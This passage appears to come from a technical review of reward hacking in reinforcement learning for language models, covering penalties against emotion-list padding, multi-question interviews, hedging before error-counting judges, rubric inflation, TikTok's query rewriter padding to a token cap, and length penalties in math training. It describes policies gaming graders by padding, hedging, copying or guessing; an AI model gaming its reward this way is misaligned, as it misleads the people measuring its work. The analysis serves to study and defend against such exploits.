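| $P_1$ | $1/(n-m+1)$ | 0.20 | 67.60 | 67.74 ± 0.15 |
| $P_2$ | $m/n$ | 0.33 | 67.79 | 68.05 ± 0.33 |
| $P_3$ | $\log m/\log n$ | 0.39 | 68.05 | 68.00 ± 0.10 |

When there are two labels, a six-word response loses at least 61% of its reward, even if it names both emotions correctly. The penalties work because they count words before the formula merges synonyms, so they now apply to added synonyms such as "joyful".

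*AffectGPT-RL* describes $P_1$ as the strictest penalty and $P_3$ as the loosest, which is true of the example but not of every short list. With two true labels and three words, $P_3$ gives 0.63, which is stricter than the 0.67 that $P_2$ gives. With a single true label, $\log m$ is zero, so $P_3$ as written removes the whole reward from any response longer than one word.

All three penalties stopped the overlong answers and lowered the score by less than one point. $P_1$ also made the reward deteriorate during training, so the researchers preferred the other two, whose scores are too close to rank. The small drop in score may overstate the harm, since the test uses the same metric that had over-rewarded lists. The run with $P_3$ kept most of the gain over an earlier model without reinforcement learning, which scored 62.52, so the lists did not account for most of that gain.

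Even with the penalty, the final model tended to produce nuanced emotion words where a simple label would do. The researchers say this partly explains why it did slightly worse than its predecessor on sentiment analysis, where the task is only to classify a feeling as positive or negative. On one such benchmark it scored 79.39, against its predecessor's 81.30.

### Several questions in one turn

A policy can also cover several possibilities by asking about all of them. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Reality*, used records of real conversations with pharmacists to train models to interview people who want medicine for a minor illness. At each point in a conversation, a language model extracted the information the pharmacist went on to obtain, and this became the target for the policy's next message.

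The content score $R_a$ is 1 if the message asks directly about any item in the target, 0.5 if it is only relevant, and 0 if it is irrelevant. Because one match is enough, a message with five questions has five chances to score 1, and the questions that miss do not lower the content score. The researchers call this the "shotgun effect".

Their full reward is

$$R = R_s(1 + \beta R_a) + \Omega$$

where $R_s$ is 1 if the policy correctly decides whether to continue or stop, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the content score. When the right decision is to continue, $\Omega$ adds 1 for exactly one question, 0.5 for two, and nothing for three or more. A second question therefore costs 0.5. If $\beta = 1$, it pays only if it raises the expected content score by more than 0.5, but if $\beta = 2$, a rise of more than 0.25 is enough. After the third question, more questions cost nothing, so ten are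 as cheap as three. The rule makes one question the best choice in most situations without strictly requiring it.

Wei, Chen and colleagues anticipated the shotgun effect but did not measure it, since they report no run without this term. Training with the term raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average format score from 0.63 to 0.92. The share of its questions that earned full marks for content also rose, from 13% to 41%, so the questions did not become less useful as their format improved.

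The researchers closed a second loophole by keeping overly generic information out of the targets. Pharmacists routinely ask whether a customer is pregnant. If that item appeared in most targets, the policy could ask about pregnancy in every conversation and usually match the target, whatever the person's symptoms. A limit on the number of questions cannot prevent this, because it takes only one question. One method they suggest is to flag any item that appears in more than, say, 80% of a sample.

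### Hedges that avoid a definite error

Reward models tend to discourage a policy from expressing doubt, but a judge that counts errors can encourage it. The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* compares a model's description of an image with a reference description, lists the differences and checks each one against the image. If the awning in the image is green, "a blue awning" is an error, but "a blue or green awning" is harder to fault, and "possibly blue" commits the model to very little.

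The first defence is to instruct the judge to count an ambiguous claim as an error if the image clearly settles the point, though the judge may accept the ambiguity if the image itself is ambiguous. Readers would want this distinction, but it depends on the judge applying it correctly every time.

The second defence is a mechanical count that ignores the image. It multiplies the reward by

$$\exp\left(-0.1 \cdot \max(0,\ n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})\right)$$

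where $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of hedging phrases and $n_{\text{free}}$ is the free allowance, one for every full 90 words. A description of 200 words may contain two hedges at no cost. A third multiplies the reward by 0.905, and five more than the allowance multiply it by 0.607. The allowance grows with length because a detailed description has more occasions for honest doubt, and the researchers want to discourage only systematic hedging.

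The trained model used 1.75 hedging phrases per hundred words without the penalty and 0.89 with it. It could use one hedge per 90 words, or 1.11 per hundred, without being penalized, so it ended slightly below that limit. The penalty had little effect on accuracy. Invented details fell from 1.60 to 1.52 per image, and omissions rose from 0.76 to 0.80. On a test set of 160 images, neither change is large enough to show that hedges had been hiding many errors.

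Counting hedges can penalize justified ones. The list of phrases includes "about", "approximately" and "appears", so "about forty people" counts against the allowance even when nobody could count the crowd exactly. The allowance also creates a small incentive to pad. A 260-word description with three hedges exceeds its allowance by one and loses almost 10% of its reward. If the model adds ten words, the third hedge is no longer penalized. The researchers don't report that their policy learned to pad this way, but they warn that a model might hedge in ways their list misses.

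### Rubrics that mostly check for presence

Many questions in medicine and science have no single answer for a grader to match. Developers increasingly grade them with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria written for one prompt, each with a weight. A language model, called the verifier, decides which criteria a response meets. In Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, every weight is positive, so the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

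$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier judges that the response meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. Mahmoud and colleagues used this reward to train a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They then had three frontier models from different companies grade the same responses with the same rubrics.

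The weak verifier gave credit too easily. Early in training on medical questions, all three reference models rejected 39% of the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit. By the end of training, they rejected 65%. With the strong verifier, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted about 53,000 such errors by cause. In 36% of them, the verifier gave credit for a whole requirement when the response met only part of it. In another 21%, it checked only whether the response was on the right topic, much as the GLM-V graders had accepted an answer that only pointed in the right direction.

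Some of the problem remained even with a better verifier. The three frontier models compared responses from before and after training with the strong verifier. With the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without them, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, they rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. As training went on, responses became much longer and made more factual claims, including more incorrect ones.

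Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the balance of criteria in the rubrics explains this. Criteria that check whether something is present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check whether something is absent, such as a false statement or forbidden content, carried 8.6%. The imbalance arises because an expert can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but can hardly list every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

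Adding a sentence can satisfy a presence criterion, and it almost never undoes one that the response already meets. The new sentence can also break an absence criterion, by introducing an error for example, but it can rarely repair one. Before training, the model met 27.6% of presence criteria and 51.6% of absence criteria. If those rates also hold by weight, it could gain up to 65% of the total reward by adding text and lose only about 4%, so even a fairly careless addition would be worth the risk.

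The results fit this account. After training, the model met 42.5% of presence criteria, up from 27.6%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell slightly to 49.6%. Responses that were longer or made more claims tended to meet more presence criteria, but not more absence criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues claim only a correlation. Establishing the cause would require retraining with different rubric weights or with added criteria against specific faults, which they leave to later work. HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, has a similar but milder imbalance, with 76.1% of its weight on presence criteria.

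Some of the added text was useful, since the judges found the trained model's answers more complete even without a rubric. Their low marks for conciseness could also reflect a dislike of length, but that alone would not explain the rise in incorrect claims. The model had learned to cover more of what a good answer might contain, and its training rubric gave too little weight to the errors and wordiness that came with the added coverage.

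### When several answers are the right answer

Covering several answers is honest when the evidence leaves several open, and useful when the reader can act on them. A person in a video may be both happy and surprised. A doctor may need to know that one illness is most likely and that another, less likely one is dangerous. Unlike "a correct number between 0 and 10", these answers rule something out. They are better still if they indicate which possibility is most likely.

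It is easy to design a grader under which listing several answers never raises the expected reward above that of naming the most likely one. Suppose that a question has one right answer and that a response naming $k$ candidates earns $1/k$ if the right one is among them. Applying $P_2$ to a grader that gives full credit for any match would have this effect. If the policy assigns the first candidate a 50% chance of being right and the second 30%, naming both earns $0.8/2 = 0.4$ on average, while naming only the first earns 0.5. The expected reward for a list is the average of its candidates' probabilities, which can never exceed the highest of them.

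However, this grader also discourages the policy from mentioning the second candidate to a reader who needs it. SimpleQA Verified uses a less strict rule, which allows a response to discuss several candidates as long as it commits to one. This works well for factual questions with a single answer, but less well for medical questions, where the second most likely answer may matter more than the most likely one.

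A grader could instead require a probability for each candidate and score the probabilities. Under a proper scoring rule, such as one based on squared error, a policy gets its highest expected score by reporting the probabilities it actually assigns. It can then name the second candidate at 30% without giving up reward. An answer that covers every number from 0 to 10 has to divide its probability among them, and it earns little if the split is even. This method works only for questions whose possible answers a program or a careful judge can tell apart, which excludes most of what a medical rubric covers.

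The question about pregnancy is harder to classify. It is an exploit when a model asks it in every conversation to collect reward, so removing it from the target makes sense. But pharmacists ask it so often because pregnancy can make a medicine unsafe. Wei, Chen and colleagues propose that later versions of their reward penalize any interview that ends without a critical safety question, such as one about allergies, even if the pharmacist in the record never asked it. This penalty would make a generic question compulsory when omitting it could cause harm.

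## TikTok's query rewriter padded its output up to a length cap

In June 2026, engineers described how a language model in TikTok's search engine had learned to pad its output. The model, CoRe (Context Relevance), has 7 billion parameters and rewrites search queries so that the engine finds more suitable videos. It began naming several things the user might have meant, and more and more of its rewrites reached the 30-token limit while the measured reward kept rising. The reward had no length penalty at that point, so only the token limit restrained length.

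### The reward before the repair

CoRe rewrites a user's query using the most recent video from their session. Someone who searches for "starter" after a video about sourdough probably wants a recipe and not a car part, and a good rewrite makes that explicit. The ranking system then scores each video's relevance to the rewrite and adds that score to its existing scores for the original query.

In training, TikTok's own relevance model, the one that ranks live search results, scores each rewrite against videos from the search logs. Users clicked some of these videos and ignored others, and the engineers add five random ones. Write $S_c$, $S_i$ and $S_r$ for the rewrite's average relevance to the clicked, ignored and random videos. Apart from limits on extreme values, the reward amounts to

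$$r_{\text{base}} = \frac{S_c}{S_i} \cdot S_c^{0.1} \cdot \left(\frac{S_c}{S_r}\right)^{0.05}$$

The first fraction dominates, and it gives some protection against vague answers like those the GLM-V graders accepted. A rewrite that fits every video slightly better raises $S_c$ and $S_i$ together, so the fraction stays the same.

The reward includes the factor $S_c^{0.1}$ because a rewrite could otherwise score well while being nearly irrelevant to the clicked videos, as long as it was even less relevant to the ignored ones. When the engineers removed this factor, the average relevance of the search results fell by 0.71%. But the factor also brings back a small incentive to be vague. If a broader rewrite raises all three relevance scores by 10%, its reward rises by about 1%.

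### Why padding paid

The engineers found two causes, one of which applied even to rewrites within the cap. CoRe had learned to append phrases that mentioned other things the user might want. In the sourdough example, it might write "sourdough starter recipe, feeding schedule, best jar, bread for beginners". The relevance model gives slightly higher scores to videos that share words with the query, and clicked videos tend to cover more topics than ignored ones from the same session. The extra words therefore raised $S_c$ a little and left $S_i$ almost unchanged.

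Language models that judge relevance can have the same bias in a much stronger form. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted the query at the start of passages that both people and language models had judged irrelevant to it. Gemma-3-4B then gave most of them the highest relevance grade, although Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B were less affected. CoRe added words to the query rather than the passage, but a model that relies on words shared between the two should respond to either change.

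The other cause of the padding was the length cap. TikTok's live system uses at most 30 tokens of a rewrite, so training scored only those tokens. A rewrite cut off mid-phrase at the cap got the same reward as one that ended there on purpose. The length penalty $\lambda$ in the inequality $\Delta Q > \lambda \Delta L$ was therefore zero, and any clause that raised measured relevance was worth adding until the rewrite reached the cap.

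A third possible cause is the training loss, rather than the reward. For each query, CoRe samples 30 rewrites, pairs the two best with the two worst, and trains on these pairs with a loss weighted mostly toward DPO. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) found that DPO's loss is larger on pairs whose preferred answer is the longer one, so training concentrates on those pairs and answers grow. On a set of human preferences called MultiPref, *BA-DPO* (2026) measured growth of 96 tokens per answer in a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 68 tokens in an 8-billion-parameter one. Some of CoRe's growth could therefore have come from the loss, even if the extra words earned very little reward. The engineers reached their diagnosis by inspection, which can't rule this out.

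### How the engineers noticed

Two warning signs appeared while every reward measure was still improving. The average rewrite grew slowly from week to week, and the share of rewrites that hit the cap rose sharply.

Testing the policy on new queries would not have exposed the problem, because the relevance model's bias towards padded rewrites applies to those queries too. Length and the cut-off rate were informative because neither was part of the reward, so training did not directly push them to look normal.

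The engineers are inconsistent about when this happened. They write in their summary that an automatic check caught the padding in production. But in their detailed description, they write that it happened in a pilot, before five months of weekly updates began, and that the fix was in place throughout those months.

### A penalty of at most 3%

The repair multiplies the reward by two factors:

$$r = r_{\text{base}} \cdot \min\left(\frac{25}{L},\, 1\right)^{0.05} \cdot 0.98^{\,c}$$

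Here $L$ is the length of the rewrite in tokens, and $c$ is 1 if the cap cut the rewrite off and 0 otherwise. A rewrite of up to 25 tokens keeps its full reward. One that finishes at exactly 30 tokens keeps $(25/30)^{0.05} \approx 0.991$ of its reward. One that the cap cuts off at 30 keeps $0.991 \times 0.98 \approx 0.971$, and more than two thirds of that deduction is for failing to finish.

A 3% deduction can be enough to discourage padding because it only has to exceed what padding adds to the score, which was little according to the engineers. Scores for rewrites of the same query differ by far more than 3%. Before this training, the average rewrite from the 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.60, and the best of the sampled rewrites scored 3.16. For example, if a 22-token rewrite scores 3.10 and a padded version, cut off at 30 tokens, scores 3.16, the penalty lowers the padded version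 to 3.07. If one place is left among the two best, the shorter rewrite now takes it, and training reinforces that rewrite instead of the padded one.

The margin by which the shorter rewrite won makes no difference. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that DPO uses only the order of the two responses in a pair, not the size of the gap between their rewards. CoRe's training drops pairs whose rewards are too close, and *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) found that a policy learns little from such pairs. But because CoRe pairs its best rewrites with its worst, the gap within a pair should usually be wide even when the candidates for second place had nearly equal rewards.

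For many queries, relevance will determine the ranking and the penalty will change nothing. If those rankings favour neither long nor short rewrites overall, the penalty can still shift the average length through queries where the rewrites are almost equally relevant, because each week's training covers millions of examples. *GRAPE* (2025), another method for training query rewriters, deliberately replaces each rewrite's similarity score with its rank, so that even a tiny difference gives a stable training signal.

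Ranking also helps explain how the padding could spread. Without a penalty, a padded rewrite needed only a slight lead in relevance to rank among the best. Even with the penalty, it can do so if the added clauses raise $S_c$ by more than about 2.6% and don't change the other two scores.

A heavier penalty might have removed those cases too, but it might also have biased the rewriter toward short outputs. *BA-DPO* tested the length penalty that Park and colleagues had added to DPO. The penalty removed 77% to 89% of the growth in length but reversed the length bias, so the resulting policy preferred the shorter response on the pairs used to measure that bias.

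### One week of data, trained twice

To test the fix, the engineers trained two candidate models on the same week of search logs, one with the penalty and one without. They evaluated both on the following week's logs.

| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share of rewrites that hit the cap | 82% | 38% |
| Main reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |
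| Relevance to clicked videos ($S_c$) | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| Relevance to clicked over random videos ($S_c/S_r$) | 11.38 | 11.83 |

The penalty cut the average length by 17% and more than halved the share of rewrites that hit the cap. All three reward measures rose. But more than a third of the rewrites still failed to finish.

The drop in average length seems to come entirely from rewrites that no longer reach the cap. If each cut-off rewrite counts as 30 tokens, the finished ones averaged about 16 tokens without the penalty and 18 to 19 with it. That fits a penalty whose largest part is for being cut off. But the engineers introduced both factors together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

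The gain in the main reward is weaker evidence than it looks, because the engineers define this measure to include the penalty, and a candidate that hits the cap less often loses less to it. If every finished rewrite stayed within 25 tokens, the penalty lowered the main reward by roughly 2.4% for the candidate trained without it and 1.1% for the other. With those deductions added back, both candidates score about 1.37, so shorter rewrites apparently neither lowered nor raised the base reward.

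The 5% rise in relevance to clicked videos is more convincing, because the penalty does not enter that measure. But it also casts doubt on the engineers' diagnosis. If added clauses had been inflating $S_c$, the candidate that padded more should have had a higher $S_c$, but it had a lower one. A rewrite that breaks off mid-phrase may match videos less well, which would hide the inflation, or DPO's own tendency to lengthen answers may have played a larger part than the engineers thought. The result could also be due to chance, because the engineers compared only one pair of training runs, and nobody outside the company has repeated the comparison.

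### The weekly promotion check

TikTok retrains CoRe every week from the version then in use, and an automatic check decides whether the new candidate replaces it. The check compares the two on searches from the following week, using seven measures. Three come from the reward and are the same as those in the table. The other four, which the engineers call stability measures, are:

- the average length of the rewrites;
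- the share that hit the cap;
- the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which falls when the policy becomes too sure of its wording;
- the surprisal, or how improbable the policy finds its own rewrites on average.

The check promotes a candidate only if it improves on all three reward measures and keeps all four stability measures within set bounds, so a large gain in reward can't make up for a doubled cut-off rate.

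Over five months the engineers trained 20 candidates and promoted the 16 that passed the check. One failed because its main reward had fallen, and three failed only on stability measures. The engineers say a check based only on reward would have passed those three, whose reward measures had barely moved. The irregularities did not return when the engineers retrained on the next week's data. The three cases support using measures other than reward, but they may have been unrelated to padding, since two of the four stability measures track token probabilities.

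The three reward measures also depend on the same relevance model, so they share its bias towards matching words. Scoring the output with an independent judge can show how much difference that makes. *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained at LinkedIn to write job-search queries from members' profiles. The best policy improved by 0.265 on a scale from −1 to 1 when scored by the language model that had supplied the training reward, but by only 0.111 when scored by a larger model from a different developer, using a slightly stricter rubric.

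### When other query writers padded or copied

Long queries have also appeared in research systems. *DeepRetrieval* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to search the medical database PubMed, rewarding it more for finding a larger share of the relevant papers. One version wrote its queries without reasoning first. After 400 training steps it was earning reward for wordy queries, and by step 600 it was repeating terms such as "ovarian atrophy" many times in one query. Testing it at step 1,000 took about 10.5 hours, compared with one hour for the versions that reasoned.

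That version found 51.9% of the relevant papers, while the version that reasoned first found 65.1% under the same reward. A reward for coverage therefore doesn't always produce padding. *DeepRetrieval* suggests that reasoning led the policy to try more varied queries early in training, before it could settle on long ones. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes similar growth in a model that wrote far too many critiques when its reward measured only how many of the human critics' points it covered.

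A query writer can also exploit its reward without padding. In *SAGE* (2025), the search engine was already good enough that copying the user's query unchanged earned a high reward, and the query writer quickly learned to copy. The researchers added a fixed penalty for copying.

An early rubric at LinkedIn did not penalize copying text from a member's profile, and the copying made queries long. The trained policy's first query averaged 105.9 characters, compared with 14 to 18 for the healthy policies. The policy scored −0.646 with the independent judge, down from 0.595 before this training. A length check like TikTok's would have easily caught this.

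Liu and colleagues then rewrote the rubric to penalize copying and trained again with GRPO. Queries now averaged 17.1 characters, but the judge's score was 0.559, still below the starting model's. They suspect that the grader occasionally rewarded copied text and that GRPO amplified those mistakes. They then added a rule that gives the lowest possible reward to any query that repeats six consecutive words from the profile or copies a date range from it. The score rose to 0.706, and the average length hardly changed, at 17.2 characters.

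## Length penalties in training for mathematical reasoning

TikTok's fix lowered a finely graded score by at most 3%. In training for mathematics, the score is usually coarser and the answers are much longer. A program gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, without scoring the thousands of tokens of reasoning before it.

Much of that reasoning is unnecessary. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model solve the MATH-500 problems, then cut its reasoning short and made it answer immediately. The model kept over 90% of its correct answers with the first three quarters of its reasoning, roughly 75% with the first half, and nearly 50% with the first quarter. Some of its wrong answers became right. A length penalty can therefore remove unneeded reasoning, but beyond some point it also removes reasoning the model needs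 to solve the problem. Whether training stops before that point depends largely on whether the penalty also applies to wrong answers.

### Four wrong answers

Suppose the penalty is 0.5 per 1,000 tokens, and GRPO samples four answers to a problem, all of them wrong.

| Tokens | Reward | Reward minus the average | Advantage | Advantage with a correctness gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.05 | +0.21 | +1.27 | 0 |
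| 300 | −0.15 | +0.11 | +0.67 | 0 |
| 800 | −0.40 | −0.14 | −0.82 | 0 |
| 900 | −0.45 | −0.19 | −1.12 | 0 |

As in the earlier group of wrong answers, GRPO reinforces the shortest answer, which may be only a guess, so the policy learns to stop reasoning early. A correctness gate, which here penalizes only correct answers for length, prevents this by giving all four answers a reward of 0. A format gate would not prevent it, because a guess can have the required format.

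Adding a correct answer to the group doesn't remove the problem. A correct answer of 1,500 tokens scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, which raises the group's average to −0.16. The correct answer is 0.41 above that average, but the 100-token guess is still 0.11 above it, so training reinforces both. With the gate, the correct answer is 0.20 above the average and every wrong answer is 0.05 below it.

The gate also changes whether a hard problem is worth attempting. Suppose 1,000 tokens of reasoning have a 30% chance of success and a 100-token guess has a 2% chance. Without the gate, reasoning earns 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 on average and guessing earns 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03, so guessing is better. With the gate, reasoning earns 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 and guessing earns 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019, so reasoning is better. The gate applies the length penalty only when the policy succeeds, which reduces the expected penalty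 for those 1,000 tokens from 0.50 to 0.15.

Even when a length penalty applies only to correct answers, the largest possible penalty must be smaller than the reward for being correct. Otherwise, a long correct answer can score worse than a wrong one. At this penalty rate, a correct answer of more than 2,000 tokens scores below 0, which is lower than any wrong answer scores.

### A small penalty that GRPO magnified

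Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Grad*, kept their penalty well within that limit, but they had no gate. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the reward

$$R = \text{correct} - 0.2 \cdot \frac{L}{3072}$$

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and 3,072 tokens is the maximum length. A correct answer never scores less than 0.8 and a wrong one never more than 0, so the reward always ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. The table shows the share of problems that each policy solved on five mathematics benchmarks, with one attempt per problem and with 1,024.

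| Training | One attempt | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 85.9% |
| GRPO, correctness only | 42.3% | 84.1% |
| GRPO with the length penalty | 15.7% | 36.3% |
| Order-Grad, correctness only | 40.6% | 88.7% |
| Order-Grad, penalty on the longest answers | 40.3% | 86.7% |

GRPO with the penalty made the model worse than it was before training. The last column shows the extent of the damage. The untrained model could solve most of the problems given enough attempts, but the penalized policy had almost stopped producing the reasoning that leads to many of those solutions.

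The collapsed policy earned less than the policy trained for correctness alone, even under the penalized reward. On the test problems, the policy trained for correctness alone would have scored at least 0.22 under that reward, assuming the full penalty of 0.2 on every answer. The collapsed policy could have scored at most 0.157. Since the collapse did not increase the reward, the training algorithm is a more likely cause than the length penalty.

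Parmas and colleagues blame interference from the length penalty but don't trace it further. GRPO's rescaling of rewards could explain the interference. An extra 1,000 tokens lower the reward by only 0.065, but when every answer in a group is wrong, the rescaling makes such differences count as much as the difference between right and wrong answers does in a group that has both.

Their own method also penalizes wrong answers for length, but fewer of them. It considers the sampled answers in sets of four, rewards correctness in the best two and penalizes length in the longest two. An answer already among the shortest gains nothing by becoming shorter, so the method gives no extra reward for cutting a brief attempt down to a guess. It removed the extremely long responses with almost no loss of accuracy.

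### Paying wrong answers can also lengthen them

Han and colleagues tested the same choice with a bonus for brevity instead of a penalty and got the opposite result. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with their method, JET. For each problem, the model writes three full answers. JET then cuts the reasoning in each answer at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and has the model finish from each cut, which adds nine shorter answers to the group.

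A correct final answer earns 0.9 and the required form earns 0.1. Correct answers also receive a length reward that falls from about 1.19 for the shortest to 0.05 for the longest. In one variant, Han and colleagues also gave wrong answers the length reward. The table gives average accuracy and average tokens per answer on five benchmarks, from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to competition problems (AIME).

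| Length reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | Olympiad | AIME 2024 | Mean tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 468 | 3,617 | 7,644 | 7,679 | 11,046 | 6,091 | 58.9% |
| None | 886 | 2,997 | 5,671 | 6,044 | 9,822 | 5,084 | 62.4% |
| Correct answers only | 605 | 2,072 | 3,872 | 4,121 | 6,641 | 3,462 | 63.3% |
| All answers | 871 | 3,823 | 7,452 | 6,997 | 9,711 | 5,771 | 60.2% |

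The paper's overall averages are lower than these plain means but fall in the same order: 2,710 tokens with the gate, 3,974 without a length reward and 4,658 when wrong answers were also rewarded for brevity. Rewarding every answer for brevity produced longer answers than using no length reward. The increase came from three of the benchmarks, while answers on GSM8K and AIME stayed about the same length.

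The paper's explanation is that a short wrong answer and a long correct one came to receive about the same reward. The reward values support this, because if wrong answers are scored on the same scale, the shortest can receive about 1.29 and the longest correct answer only 1.05. The length reward then no longer singles out short correct answers, which weakens the pressure to shorten correct reasoning. This explains the lack of shortening better than it explains the growth in length.

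Another result in the same experiments is a reason for caution. With the gate in place, the mean length rose from 3,462 tokens to 5,686 when Han and colleagues raised the weight of the length reward from 1.0 to 1.5 and the weight of correctness from 0.9 to 1.0. They attribute this to the stronger signal of an all-or-nothing correctness reward, but it's hard to see why a larger bonus for brevity would strengthen that signal. Some of the differences may be variation between training runs.

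An ungated length term, which also rewards wrong answers for being short, can fail in either direction because the policy can raise its reward by writing less or by being correct more often, and longer reasoning often helps it to be correct. When most groups contain only wrong answers, the answers differ in reward only by length, and the policy moves towards short guesses. Correctness has more influence when most groups contain some correct answers, and the length term then does little to limit longer reasoning. This explanation fits the starting models' accuracy on MATH-500, which was 47% for the model that collapsed and 80% for the one whose answers grew.

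### One length reward at four weights

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison of gated and ungated rewards. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 40,000 competition problems. In the ungated version, an answer receives 1 if it is correct, plus $w$ if it is no longer than 4,000 tokens. With $w = 1$, a wrong answer of 500 tokens receives the same reward as a correct one of 5,000. In the gated version, an answer receives $w$ only if it is both correct and within the limit.

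They ran both versions with GRPO and with their own algorithm, GDPO, which rescales each reward separately within the group before adding them. In a group of two answers, GRPO gives the better one the same advantage whether it leads on one reward or both, whereas GDPO gives it twice the advantage when it leads on both. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, with the share of answers over 4,000 tokens in brackets. Before training, accuracy was 55.4%, and 85.6% of answers were over 4,000 tokens.

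| Weight $w$ | GRPO, ungated | GRPO, gated | GDPO, ungated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 53.1% (0.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
| 0.75 | 51.2% (2.5%) | 55.5% (38.3%) | 54.4% (1.5%) | 56.0% (31.9%) |
| 0.5 | 52.1% (2.3%) | 56.5% (43.8%) | 53.8% (0.8%) | 57.7% (32.1%) |
| 0.25 | 53.3% (4.9%) | 56.8% (51.2%) | 54.7% (3.9%) | 57.7% (32.8%) |

None of the ungated runs matched the accuracy of the untrained model, even when the length reward had only a quarter of the weight of the correctness reward. AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points and no single comparison means much, but the gate raised accuracy in all eight comparisons, at every weight and with both algorithms. On the easier MATH benchmark, the gate made little difference. With GRPO and a weight of 0.25, accuracy was 94.0% without it and 94.4% with it.

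The gated policies also wrote much longer answers, which may explain some of their advantage. Length can't explain all of it, because at a weight of 1.0, gated GDPO went over the limit less than half as often as gated GRPO and was still more accurate. A fairer test would have added an ungated run with a looser limit, so that the gated and ungated policies used about the same number of tokens.

Lowering the weight had so little effect, according to Liu and colleagues, because the length reward is much easier to obtain than the correctness reward. When a smaller model was trained with either algorithm, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. GRPO's rescaling probably adds to the problem, because when every answer in a group is wrong, it produces the same advantages for any positive $w$.

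The smaller model also had problems with both short and long answers within one GRPO run. Its answers shortened quickly at first, and its correctness then recovered for a while. After about 400 steps, correctness began to fall again and the longest answers in each batch grew sharply, although almost every answer was still within the limit.

### A diluted comparison

A gate does not settle every question about how to compare lengths. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, start from a gated reward of $1 - \gamma L$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and find two faults in it. One, which they call dilution of the length baseline, comes from averaging over the whole group. Let $\rho$ be the share of answers that are correct and $\bar L_C$ the average length of the correct ones. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a correct answer of length $L$ has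 the advantage

$$(1 - \rho) - \gamma\,(L - \rho \bar L_C)$$

The formula compares $L$ with only a fraction of $\bar L_C$, the average length of the correct answers, because wrong answers add nothing to the average reward. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, with 1,000 and 1,400 tokens. The formula compares them with 300 tokens instead of 1,200. The shorter one is penalized for 700 extra tokens, even though it is 200 tokens shorter than the average correct answer. With $\gamma = 0.0005$, its advantage is 0.40, compared with 0.75 without the penalty.

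The derivation is correct, but the harm may be smaller than it suggests. Dilution lowers both correct answers by 0.45, so the shorter one keeps its lead of 0.20 over the longer one. The lead of correct answers over wrong ones shrinks, but GRPO's rescaling restores most of it. After rescaling, the two correct answers have advantages of about +2.22 and +1.11, compared with +1.73 each without a penalty.

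The experiments also don't fully match the derivation. Peng and colleagues propose comparing the length of each correct answer only with that of other correct answers. Their derivation implies that putting wrong answers back into the comparison should make the penalty too strong, but when they did this, answers grew from 3,248 tokens to 3,973 on MATH-500 and from 9,616 to 11,111 on AIME 2025. They then describe dilution as weakening the pressure for brevity, which is the opposite of what their derivation implies. Separating the two comparisons did save tokens, but the reason remains unclear.

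### Gating by multiplication

Li and colleagues use a multiplicative penalty with no explicit gate, but they show that it is equivalent to a gated penalty when the reward is 0 or 1. Let $S$ be the length factor, a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying the reward by $S$ gives a wrong answer $0 \cdot S = 0$ and a correct answer $1 \cdot S = S$. Subtracting a gated penalty of $1 - S$ also gives a wrong answer 0 and a correct answer $1 - (1 - S) = S$.

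Multiplying the reward by a length factor and gating a length penalty have different effects when quality is scored on a continuous scale, as it is with a reward model. A gate then needs a quality threshold above which the penalty applies. With the coefficient that Li and colleagues use for mathematics, multiplying leaves a response of average length with about 75% of its reward, so two such responses with qualities of 0.51 and 0.49 receive 0.38 and 0.37. A gate that subtracts 0.25 above a threshold of 0.5 reverses their order, because the better response drops to 0.26 while the other keeps 0.49. Multiplying also shrinks the penalty gradually as quality falls, instead of removing it all at once at a threshold.

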